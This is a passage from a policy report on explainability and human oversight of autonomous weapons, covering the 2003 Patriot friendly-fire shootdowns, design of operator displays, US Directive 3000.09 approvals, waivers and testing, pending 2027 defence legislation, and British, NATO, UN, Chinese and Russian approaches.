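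The F/A-18 case involved confusion about what the system would do next. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), Patriot operators saw what appeared to be a ballistic missile, though there was none, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready as a precaution. Because the battery was in automatic mode, it fired without a further command once a launcher was ready.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, investigated Patriot's performance from August 2003 to June 2004. Its full report is classified, but in the public summary the task force described the operating protocol as "largely automatic" and said operators were trained to trust the software, according to MIT Technology Review. It also criticised the equipment used to identify friendly aircraft and the failure to combine Patriot's radar picture with data from other sensors, SpaceNews reported.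 The task force recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to software, displays and training.

The protocol would have made more sense in a heavy missile attack, but the batteries engaged only nine Iraqi missiles, while coalition aircraft flew more than 41,000 sorties. That was over 4,500 friendly flights for every missile, so even a very low rate of false alarms was likely to endanger friendly crews. The two aircraft made up 18% of the 11 engagements. That rate led the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre to request a separate study of human performance, which the U.S. Army Research Laboratory published.

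Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* notes that the board called the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that it had never received a robust fix. An Army briefing listed "atrophied" air-defence skills among the causes and recommended identifying aircraft by procedure, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Such procedures might include flight corridors that crews know in advance. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, wrote for CNAS (2017) that the human aspects of automation are often the hardest to resolve.

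The Patriot shootdowns weaken the case for relying on explainable software alone. Engineers could read every rule in the system, but the crews still fired. The crews lacked knowledge of the system's usual mistakes, a clear view of what it would do next, and evidence about the track from outside the system.

### Explanations that fit the time available

An air-defence crew could receive five kinds of explanation, at different times.

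| Information | When the crew receives it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known failure conditions | In training | A friendly aircraft descending towards the battery can look like an anti-radiation missile |
| Current mode and next action | Continuously | "Automatic: will fire at track 7 in 4 seconds" |
| Warning of untested conditions | When they arise | "Data link lost: identification not tested in this state" |
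| One reason for a proposal | With the proposal | "No reply to identification query" |
| Full explanation | Before and after the mission | Error rates by type of aircraft, and a replay of the log |

Knowledge of failure conditions is probably the most valuable, because using it takes almost no time once a crew has learned it. A crew that knows the first example will be suspicious of a lone "missile" where friendly aircraft are returning to base. Ordinary practice does not teach this well. If the software makes one mistake in 1,000 tracks and a training session has 50 tracks, the chance of meeting even one mistake is

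1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

so most sessions would teach the crew that the software is always right. Instructors have to insert mistakes on purpose, and choose ones that the software really makes. They also need to include correct warnings that look strange, or crews may learn to reject good advice.

Displaying the mode and next action is inexpensive and needs no access to the inside of a neural network. It might have prevented the F/A-18 shootdown, since the officers needed to know that readying a launcher in automatic mode would fire it. A display of the current mode alone could satisfy Directive 3000.09, but the crew would still have to work out what the mode will do, so it is better to also show the next action and the seconds remaining before it.

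A warning that conditions are untested is useful if it calls for a simple action, such as switching to semi-automatic mode, that doesn't require the operator to judge the target. Conventional software can give some of these warnings reliably, for example when a munition's camera is pointed down at an angle that testers never tried. Warnings based on how unfamiliar an image looks are less reliable. A crew may also take the absence of a warning as proof that all is well, when the system may have failed to detect a problem.

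An operator can read a single reason in a second or two, but designers have to choose it with care. "No reply to identification query" was true of the Tornado and would have made the crew more likely to fire. Swaroop and colleagues gave their participants one short reason that was easy to check, and under time pressure they still followed 59% of the poor advice. The strongest evidence against the proposal, such as "Track began in friendly flight corridor", may be more useful because it gives the operator a specific reason to hesitate and shows them where to look. If there is no such evidence, a short screen that lets the operator keep watching the radar picture is probably better than a justification. These suggestions follow from the accidents and experiments, but nobody appears to have published a test of them with air-defence crews.

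A full explanation belongs before and after the mission. Beforehand, commanders deciding whether to allow automatic mode can study error rates, known false cues and the limits of past tests. Afterwards, the crew can replay the log, see which tracks the software got wrong and compare its explanations with their own reasoning.

### Operators as handlers

Wood proposes that soldiers treat opaque AI as handlers treat dogs. The proposal fits these time limits well, because a handler needs no explanation at the moment of action. Wood also argues that "handler" makes responsibility clearer than "user", since the person who releases a dog answers for what it does. He offers the comparison only as a starting point and expects people eventually to work with such systems as collaborators.

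Wood separates trust in a system's performance from trust in its moral qualities. A crew may learn from experience that a munition reliably finds and hits vehicles, but they can't tell from this whether it takes account of nearby civilians. Safeguards for civilians can make a weapon seem less reliable, because they sometimes prevent it from striking. A crew that judges a weapon only by its hits could therefore come to prefer a version that is more dangerous to civilians.

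Experience is also harder to gain with a munition than with a dog. A dog and its handler train together for months, and the handler sees each mistake. A one-way munition destroys itself, so the crew may never learn whether it hit a tank or a bus. Crews would have to do most of their practice in simulators or with recorded flights. Dogs also often show hesitation, while a network can display a confidence score of 0.93 when it mistakes a bus for a target.

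One advantage of munitions over dogs is that a thousand crews can pool their reports about the network they all use. Retraining can make those reports out of date, so a service that wants handlers would have to update its weapons less often, or give crews a list of changed behaviour and new practice sessions with each update. The proposal is sound on those terms and resembles how pilots qualify on a new type of aircraft. The weapons would still need testing, because otherwise people would be killed while crews learned how the weapons behave.

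### Explanations that change with the operator's state

Another proposal is to let the display adapt to the operator. In *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments*, Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues (2025) describe a system that would measure brain activity, heart signals and eye movements to estimate workload, stress and trust. An overloaded operator would get a short summary or a brief statement of confidence, and a relaxed one would get more detail. The framework is conceptual, and they have not tested it with operators.

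Shortening explanations when the operator's workload is high makes sense, but much simpler signals than heart rate could trigger it. The system already tracks how many missiles are approaching and how many seconds remain. A racing heart could mean that the operator doubts the software, or only that the ship is under attack. A display that rearranges itself during an attack could also confuse a crew that had practised with a fixed layout.

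A bigger concern is that the framework is meant to maintain the operator's trust. When the AI performs poorly, Fernando and colleagues suggest, among other measures, reassuring explanations to restore that trust. For a weapon, this could be dangerous. If the software has started to misidentify aircraft, the operator should trust it less, and the display should help the operator switch off the automatic functions.

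### Approval without time to judge

The strongest objection to relying on an operator's approval is that it may be merely nominal. Wood and Rebera point out that a person can be part of the decision process but lack the speed, understanding or attention to intervene. They also treat judgment as a finite resource. An officer who has already examined 60 targets that day may have little judgment left for the next one, even if the schedule allows ten minutes.

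*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes a related argument about software agents that carry out long tasks and ask users for permission. After many routine requests, users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. People who rarely do a task themselves also lose the skills they need to supervise it. Most of the paper's evidence comes from office work and programming, but the Patriot crews' "atrophied" skills are a military example. The paper recommends deliberate pauses at important decisions, regular rotation of supervisors, and practice in doing the work without AI. These measures suit planned strikes, but in the missile example, a pause of a few seconds could lead to the loss of the ship.

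Ten approvals in 8 seconds should not count as ten judgments, so for fast defence it is more honest to treat the switch to automatic mode as the human decision and to focus on making it well. A commander can limit the mode to a sector of sky, a type of threat and a period of time. A veto is still worth keeping because an operator may be able to stop a single obvious mistake, such as a launch against a track that the crew has just identified as a friendly helicopter.

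A service can measure how much operator approval contributes by having instructors mix false targets in with real ones during exercises and count how many of each the operators confirm. Suppose they confirm 98 of 100 real targets and 95 of 100 false ones. Their approval stops only 5% of the wrongful attacks and also blocks 2% of the proper ones. If the same operators reject 80 of the 100 false targets when they have a minute and a separate video picture, the service learns how much time and evidence a meaningful approval requires.

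The future shift to human monitoring in the US targeting doctrine of April 2026 makes such measurements more urgent. The military expects AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it, and to raise the tempo of operations. The doctrine also warns that forces "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and an appendix on past experience states that automation does not replace human thinking, according to NDTV. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but does not supply them.

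In NDTV's report, several targeting experts suggested that AI software could give people more reason to stop by comparing proposed targets with public sources such as Google Maps and flagging any discrepancy for a person to review. A message that a public map shows a school at the target takes two seconds to read, and staff can check it in a few minutes. This would not help against an incoming missile, but it could be more useful to a planner with limited time than a longer justification for the strike.

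Monitoring attacks instead of approving each one also changes which mistake matters most, from accepting bad advice to failing to notice an attack that the software has already begun. Kahn and colleagues could measure only the first mistake, because their participants always answered first and then received a suggestion. Their encouraging result for the West Point cadets therefore does not show how well they would monitor a system that acts unless someone stops it.

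## Approval, testing and waivers in the United States and elsewhere

The US Department of Defense enforces Directive 3000.09 mainly by requiring senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons and testers to examine every weapon that the directive covers. In 2026 the department sped up some of its approvals, while Congress considered writing the review into law.

### Who signs and what they check

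The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a weapon before formal development. The weapon needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group that includes lawyers, testers and AI specialists advises these officials.

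Fielding means making a weapon, including a prototype, available for operational use. A service that sends an experimental munition to a war therefore needs the second approval. If it buys a finished munition from a company, it presumably needs only that approval.

Section 4 of the directive lists what the officials must verify each time.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
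|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate judgment over the use of force | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, training and doctrine allow it |
| Limits on engagements | The design respects limits on time and area and accounts for risks to non-targets | No separate item |
| Safety, anti-tamper and cybersecurity | The design addresses them | The programme has implemented them and monitors changes in environment, data and use |
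| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Interface | No separate item | Trained operators can readily understand it, see the system's status and switch functions on and off |
| AI ethical principles | Plans exist to ensure consistency | Deployment and use will be consistent |
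| Law | Preliminary legal review complete | Legal review complete |

The list names safety, anti-tamper, cybersecurity and the interface. It covers explainability only through the ethical principles, which do not use the word. The closest principle is "Traceable", but a programme could satisfy it by keeping good records of its training pictures and still be unable to find out why the network gave the bus a score of 0.93. The officials could refuse approval under paragraph 1.2.a, but no item on their list prompts them to check whether the network's scores can be explained.

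The lists are also vague about safety. Neither cites the safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, although the directive's design requirements do. The fielding list cites three other documents, one of which belongs to a requirements process that the department decided to abolish in August 2025. The omission is probably careless drafting, since the standard still applies, but it allows officials to complete the list without consulting the hazard log.

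For a learned component, the most useful item is monitoring changes in environment, data and use, because any such change can make earlier test results irrelevant.

### Which weapons are exempt

The Department of Defense exempts four groups of weapons from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft, against sudden or massed attacks
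- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed unmanned vehicles and vessels
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

The defensive weapons in this list are exempt only if they select equipment ("materiel") as targets, not people. But the department's dictionary counts aircraft as materiel whether or not someone is flying them. A Patriot battery defending a base in automatic mode would therefore probably be exempt, even though Patriot crews killed three friendly airmen in 2003.

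A munition that attacks any tank it finds needs a review, but one that can attack only targets an operator has selected is exempt. A munition with both modes needs the review, even if the programme promises that operators will normally select the targets. Field commanders need approval to modify an exempt weapon to act outside its exemption.

An exemption removes only the senior review. The weapon must still meet the design and testing requirements. Department guidance is supposed to require programmes to document why they qualify for the exemption, before development and again before fielding.

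An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change enough to fall outside the original approval. The department does not say whether a retrained network, which may have the same code but entirely different weights, counts as a changed algorithm. A sensible approval would settle this beforehand, for example by covering new weights only if they are used for the same types of target and terrain and pass a fixed set of tests.

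### The waiver for urgent need

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The directive does not define urgent need, set an expiry date for the waiver or require anyone to publish it. A waiver removes the reviews but not the requirements in paragraph 1.2.a, so engineers would still have to make the munition safe, though the senior officials would no longer have to confirm that they had.

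A waiver can be reasonable in an emergency. If an enemy starts using a new drone that existing defences can't stop, a weapon with a known 1% error rate may save more lives than it endangers. That argument weakens every month, because the service has had more time to complete the review. An expiry date of, say, 180 days would allow emergency use without letting a waiver become a permanent approval.

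### What is known about past reviews

The public knows almost nothing about how the review works in practice. In March 2019, more than six years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to go through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. After the 2023 revision, officials refused to discuss any particular weapon. One told DefenseScoop that the new process had started but the details were classified.

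Outsiders can't tell whether the count of zero by 2019 means that the services avoided autonomous weapons, that the exemptions covered everything they wanted, or that programmes classified their weapons as semi-autonomous. Since December 2024, a law has required the department to report to Congress each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, which helps the committees but not the public.

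The department's public statements do little to clarify the directive either. In 2026 an official told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive an operator had always been "in the loop" when forces used autonomous functions. The directive has never required that, and its senior review is meant for weapons that can attack without an operator's approval.

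### Testing, and testing again

Section 3 of the directive also applies to exempt weapons, whichever purchasing route a programme takes. Testers must run developmental trials while engineers are still changing the design, then operational trials with realistic users and opponents. They must also look for unexpected behaviour, repeatedly attack the weapon's computers, and verify that any AI is robust.

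The Department of Defense also requires testers to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the autonomy software on new data. This requirement is in tension with the others, because after the first operational trials every change must undergo suitable testing to make sure that it has not weakened critical safety features.

The requirements to correct faults quickly and to test corrections both serve safety. If a munition starts attacking buses, a quick correction saves lives, but an untested correction may introduce a different error. Suppose the enemy welds cages onto its tanks, engineers retrain the network in 3 days, and a test range can run 100 trials a day. Supporting a claimed error rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 trials without an error, or another 30 days. During that month, crews have to use the old network, use the new one untested, or stop using the munition.

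A staged release is probably best. After 3 days and 300 trials without an error, the service could claim an error rate below 1 in 100 and release the new network for use in areas with almost no civilians. It could widen the area as more results came in. The directive allows for this, because it calls for "appropriate" tests and encourages simulation, but it does not describe such a scheme.

The rules for deciding how much to retest suit conventional software better than neural networks. They depend on "operating states", such as searching or attacking, and on a matrix that records which states the weapon can move between. A munition with four states (travelling, searching, attacking and returning) has 12 possible transitions between them. Adding a fifth state, "waiting for the operator", gives testers 8 more transitions to examine, for a total of 20. Changes to the matrix may require new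 operational trials of the whole weapon.

Retraining a munition's neural network adds no new states or transitions between them, but it can change what triggers a transition. For example, the munition may now move from searching to attacking when it sees a bus. A programme that checked only the matrix of states and transitions could conclude that little had changed, so programmes also need a rule that new weights require new trials with buses, tanks and mud.

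### The shrinking test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sets standards for operational tests, approves the test plans of major programmes, and can order new trials after a change. Congress created the office in 1983 because the armed services had been judging their own weapons.

In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office's staff from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support. The department said this would remove duplicated work and save more than $300 million a year. The 2027 budget request then proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Congress had not settled 2027 defence spending by mid-November, so the funding cut remained a proposal.

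Operational testing continues under the services' own test organisations, but the cuts leave fewer people outside the services who can notice that a test was too easy. Their expertise is especially valuable for learned components, because a weak test looks much like a strong one on paper. Two reports may each record 3,000 trials without an error, and a specialist has to ask whether the trials included difficult cases, such as buses on muddy roads.

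The saving is also small, at $300 million, or about 0.03% of the $1.15 trillion that the House of Representatives' defence bill would authorise for 2027. Even if the office duplicated the services' tests, the department could have moved its specialists to AI and software, where the directive has added work.

### Counter-drone weapons and the cost of delay

On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up approvals of counter-drone weapons and sensors. It covers operating authority, radio frequencies, weapons safety and legal reviews. ExecutiveGov reports that legal reviews of weapons should take 10 days once reviewers have the necessary information, and that officials will issue interim approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk.

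The most important provision here bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system, configuration and use "unless a material change creates a new risk", according to the department's announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer. If the Army has reviewed a jammer for guarding an airfield, the Navy should not spend months reviewing the same jammer for the same job. A second team of reviewers sometimes catches the first team's mistakes, but one good review that every service can read is usually a better use of scarce specialists.

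The exception for new risks is harder to apply, because often nobody knows whether a change creates a new risk until someone has reviewed it. A retrained classifier may look like a routine update but start to mistake light aircraft for drones. Officials could avoid this problem by treating each version of the weights as a separate "configuration", but the announcement does not say whether they must.

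This matters more for counter-drone weapons than for most others, because many of them defend bases under an operator's supervision and so are exempt from the senior review. That leaves the safety review as one of the few times anyone outside the programme examines the weapon.

The memorandum also tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a weapon. A corrected version dated 5 November instructs officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction" and report them to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). Anyone who rejects a request must explain why in writing.

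Delay does cost lives in war. Suppose drones attack an overseas base once every 50 days on average and kill one person each time, and a new weapon would stop 60% of the attacks. A 30-day review then costs

(30 ÷ 50) × 1 × 0.6 = 0.36 lives

on average. The review is still worth holding if it has a 5% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise bring down a helicopter with ten people on board, because it then saves 0.5 lives. Records of past attacks supply the first figure, but the second is unknown until someone tests the weapon, so it is easy to leave out. The paperwork tilts the decision further, since an official who says no has to write a justification and an official who says yes apparently does not.

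The memorandum does not change the rules on when forces may use these weapons or authorise compromises to public safety. It covers only counter-drone systems, so a service could not use it to skip a review of the munition over the valley.

### The defence bill for 2027

The senior review is set by a directive, which the department can rewrite by itself and is now rewriting on the president's orders. Congress could make the review harder to change by writing it into law, which only Congress can amend. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would make the existing review law. According to the committee's summary, quoted in Breaking Defense (2026), the bill would also set testing requirements, prohibit some uses and create a "centralized incident reporting repository".

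According to Liang, the bill would require weapons to allow operator supervision, provide a way to intervene or stop, and include fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. Programmes would have to keep records of target-selection data and logic. The repository would track failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, so that a crew whose munition almost attacked a bus could warn every other crew using the same network. The bill would also ban using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee nevertheless largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

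The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill by Senator Mark Kelly, would require enough information on a weapon's "decision logic" for operators to understand and oversee it. This goes further than the directive's requirement for feedback on system status, but it applies only to the "maximum extent practicable". In a rule-based weapon, the decision logic is the rule that triggered the attack, but even a complete log from a neural network would not explain why the network chose a label. Congress would therefore need to state whether such a log is enough.

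Most of the committee's wording follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The version that the U.S. Senate (2026) published applies its review clause to autonomous weapons and "supporting artificial intelligence capabilities". That could cover targeting software such as Maven, whose status under the directive is unclear. The House committee's draft would instead have the Pentagon write guidelines for AI that recommends targets or otherwise influences the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. On weapons themselves, the House text mostly instructs the department to update its own directive.

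None of this was law in early December 2026. On 22 July, the House passed its bill, which includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. In the Senate, a motion to begin debate had failed on 14 July by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that Democrats objected to military action against Iran and to the bill's total cost, not to the AI sections.

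Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that negotiators were trying to finish a joint version of the bill after the November elections. Democrats will control both chambers from January. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the bill's future uncertain and says spending is the hardest dispute. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new members take their seats, it lapses and the next Congress has to start again.

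### Speed and independent checks

Project Agincourt, which Hegseth created on 30 September 2026, would change how the Pentagon buys autonomous weapons. Companies would work directly with combat units, and a new Autonomous Warfare Command would open by October 2027. Its leaders wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale", according to MeriTalk. The Senate committee's bill would give a similar command its own authority to run operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Support in Congress for the command looked tenuous in early December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

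There are good arguments for faster review. Drones and the defences against them change within weeks, so a weapon that spends two years in review may be useless when it arrives. Units in combat also meet disguises and jamming that no tester would have thought of. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that an AI policy can be outdated within six months, and that the United States has to respond to what its adversaries introduce.

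Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for updating the directive under President Biden, is less worried about the rewrite than many Democrats. He trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons, though he would like Congress to secure the human role in decisions to use force. Commanders have a strong interest in weapons that work, and a munition that often misses tanks or attacks its own side will soon lose support.

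That incentive is weaker for mistakes that harm civilians, since a unit may never find out about them. A dangerous weapon can then look successful because it performs well in combat. A command that needs thousands of weapons by a fixed date also has a reason to accept an easy test, even if everyone involved is honest. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, fears that the department will put policies into effect before thinking through the consequences.

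Fast approval and independent testing conflict less than this debate suggests. An independent tester can work beside the developers from the start, keep a set of test images that they never see, and test every new version on those images overnight. The months of delay come largely from waiting for documents, test ranges and signatures. The department could shorten those waits by hiring more testers, but it has cut their number instead. Quick interim approvals make sense for jammers and sensors, because most of their errors can be corrected. A learned component that can start a lethal attack should be tested by someone whose career does not depend on the weapon's success.

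### Britain and NATO

Britain's main rule is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. Its first part is a directive that ministry staff must follow, and contracts can extend it to suppliers. It is not a law. It covers all AI in defence, including office software and planning tools, so it applies to a targeting program whether or not the program counts as a weapon.

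JSP 936 puts into practice five ethical principles from 2022. One requires AI systems to be reliable, robust and secure. Another, "understanding", covers explanation and audit. The ministry accepts that some machine-learning systems are difficult to explain fully, and in those cases it requires that people be able to audit either the system or its outputs well enough to satisfy whoever is accountable for the system. This is more practical than the American clause because it gives programmes an alternative when nobody can explain a network. However, it also lets them rely heavily on tests of the outputs, despite their limits.

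Britain says it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. Its policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets, and no revised policy was publicly known in early December 2026. The only sign of a change is one line in 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, a Russian news item about the Pentagon, which mentions a *Financial Times* report that Britain might allow AI to choose targets in war. This second-hand mention is too little to show what the Ministry of Defence is considering.

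NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in October 2021. One of them, "Explainability and Traceability", calls for AI applications to be appropriately understandable and transparent. Another calls for testing of safety, security and robustness throughout a system's life. The principles are a political commitment, and NATO cannot stop a member from fielding a weapon that does not meet them. NATO decides by consensus, so the United States agreed to the principles. Five years later, its diplomats helped to remove similar wording from the United Nations text.

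| Text | Safety and security | Traceability | Explanation | Whether it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Named requirements, with standards | Auditable technologies and data | "Explainable by relevant personnel", with no standard | Binds the department, which can change or waive parts of it |
| British JSP 936 | Reliable, robust and secure | Audit of the system or its outputs | Understanding suited to the person and the task | Binds the ministry, and suppliers through contracts |
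| NATO principles | Testing and assurance throughout the system's life | Named principle | Named in the same principle | Political commitment |
| UN guiding principles (2019) | Risk assessment, physical security and protection against hacking and false data | None | None | Not binding |

### The United Nations talks

The principles in the last row come from talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons there for more than a decade. They decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a new rule.

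In 2023 the governments' expert group agreed that states should, when necessary, limit an autonomous weapon's targets, duration, area and scale, and train its operators. In September 2026 the group reached consensus on the elements of a possible agreement but did not settle the agreement's legal status, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). By then the text no longer mentioned explainability or traceability, so a weapon whose behaviour nobody can explain could satisfy it more easily than NATO's principles.

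The treaty's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and ended before dawn on 21 November. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. Seven of them, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Some formal sessions were also cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, diplomats said in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026).

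The conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity, noting that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported negotiations a month earlier.

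The Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. This could restore some of what the text lost, because a state would need test results and records to show that a weapon was predictable. Governments might accept such a ban more readily than a duty of explainability, because they would not necessarily have to explain each of the weapon's decisions.

### China and Russia

China has not published a counterpart to Directive 3000.09, so outsiders do not know who approves its weapons or which tests they must pass. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, acts without any human intervention, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon apparently must have all five features to be unacceptable, so adding a working stop command would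 take it out of that category. Acceptable weapons should be secure, reliable and under human control, but the paper does not include a way to check this.

Russia argues that existing law is sufficient. Its papers for the talks describe reliability, limits on targets and area, and the ability to intervene as possible forms of human control, but let each state choose among them. Russia has published no approval procedure as detailed as the American one. Ukraine's descriptions of the captured V2U drone suggest that Russia already uses weapons that select targets by themselves, but contain no evidence about the drone's safety testing.

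Britain, China and Russia are bound by Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires parties to determine whether the use of a new weapon would break international law. The United States has not joined the protocol but requires legal reviews under its own policy. Article 36 does not mention safety engineering, cybersecurity or explainability, but a lawyer has to know how a weapon will behave before judging whether its use would be lawful. For a machine-learned component, the testers have to provide that knowledge. States do not have to publish their reviews, and no international body checks them.
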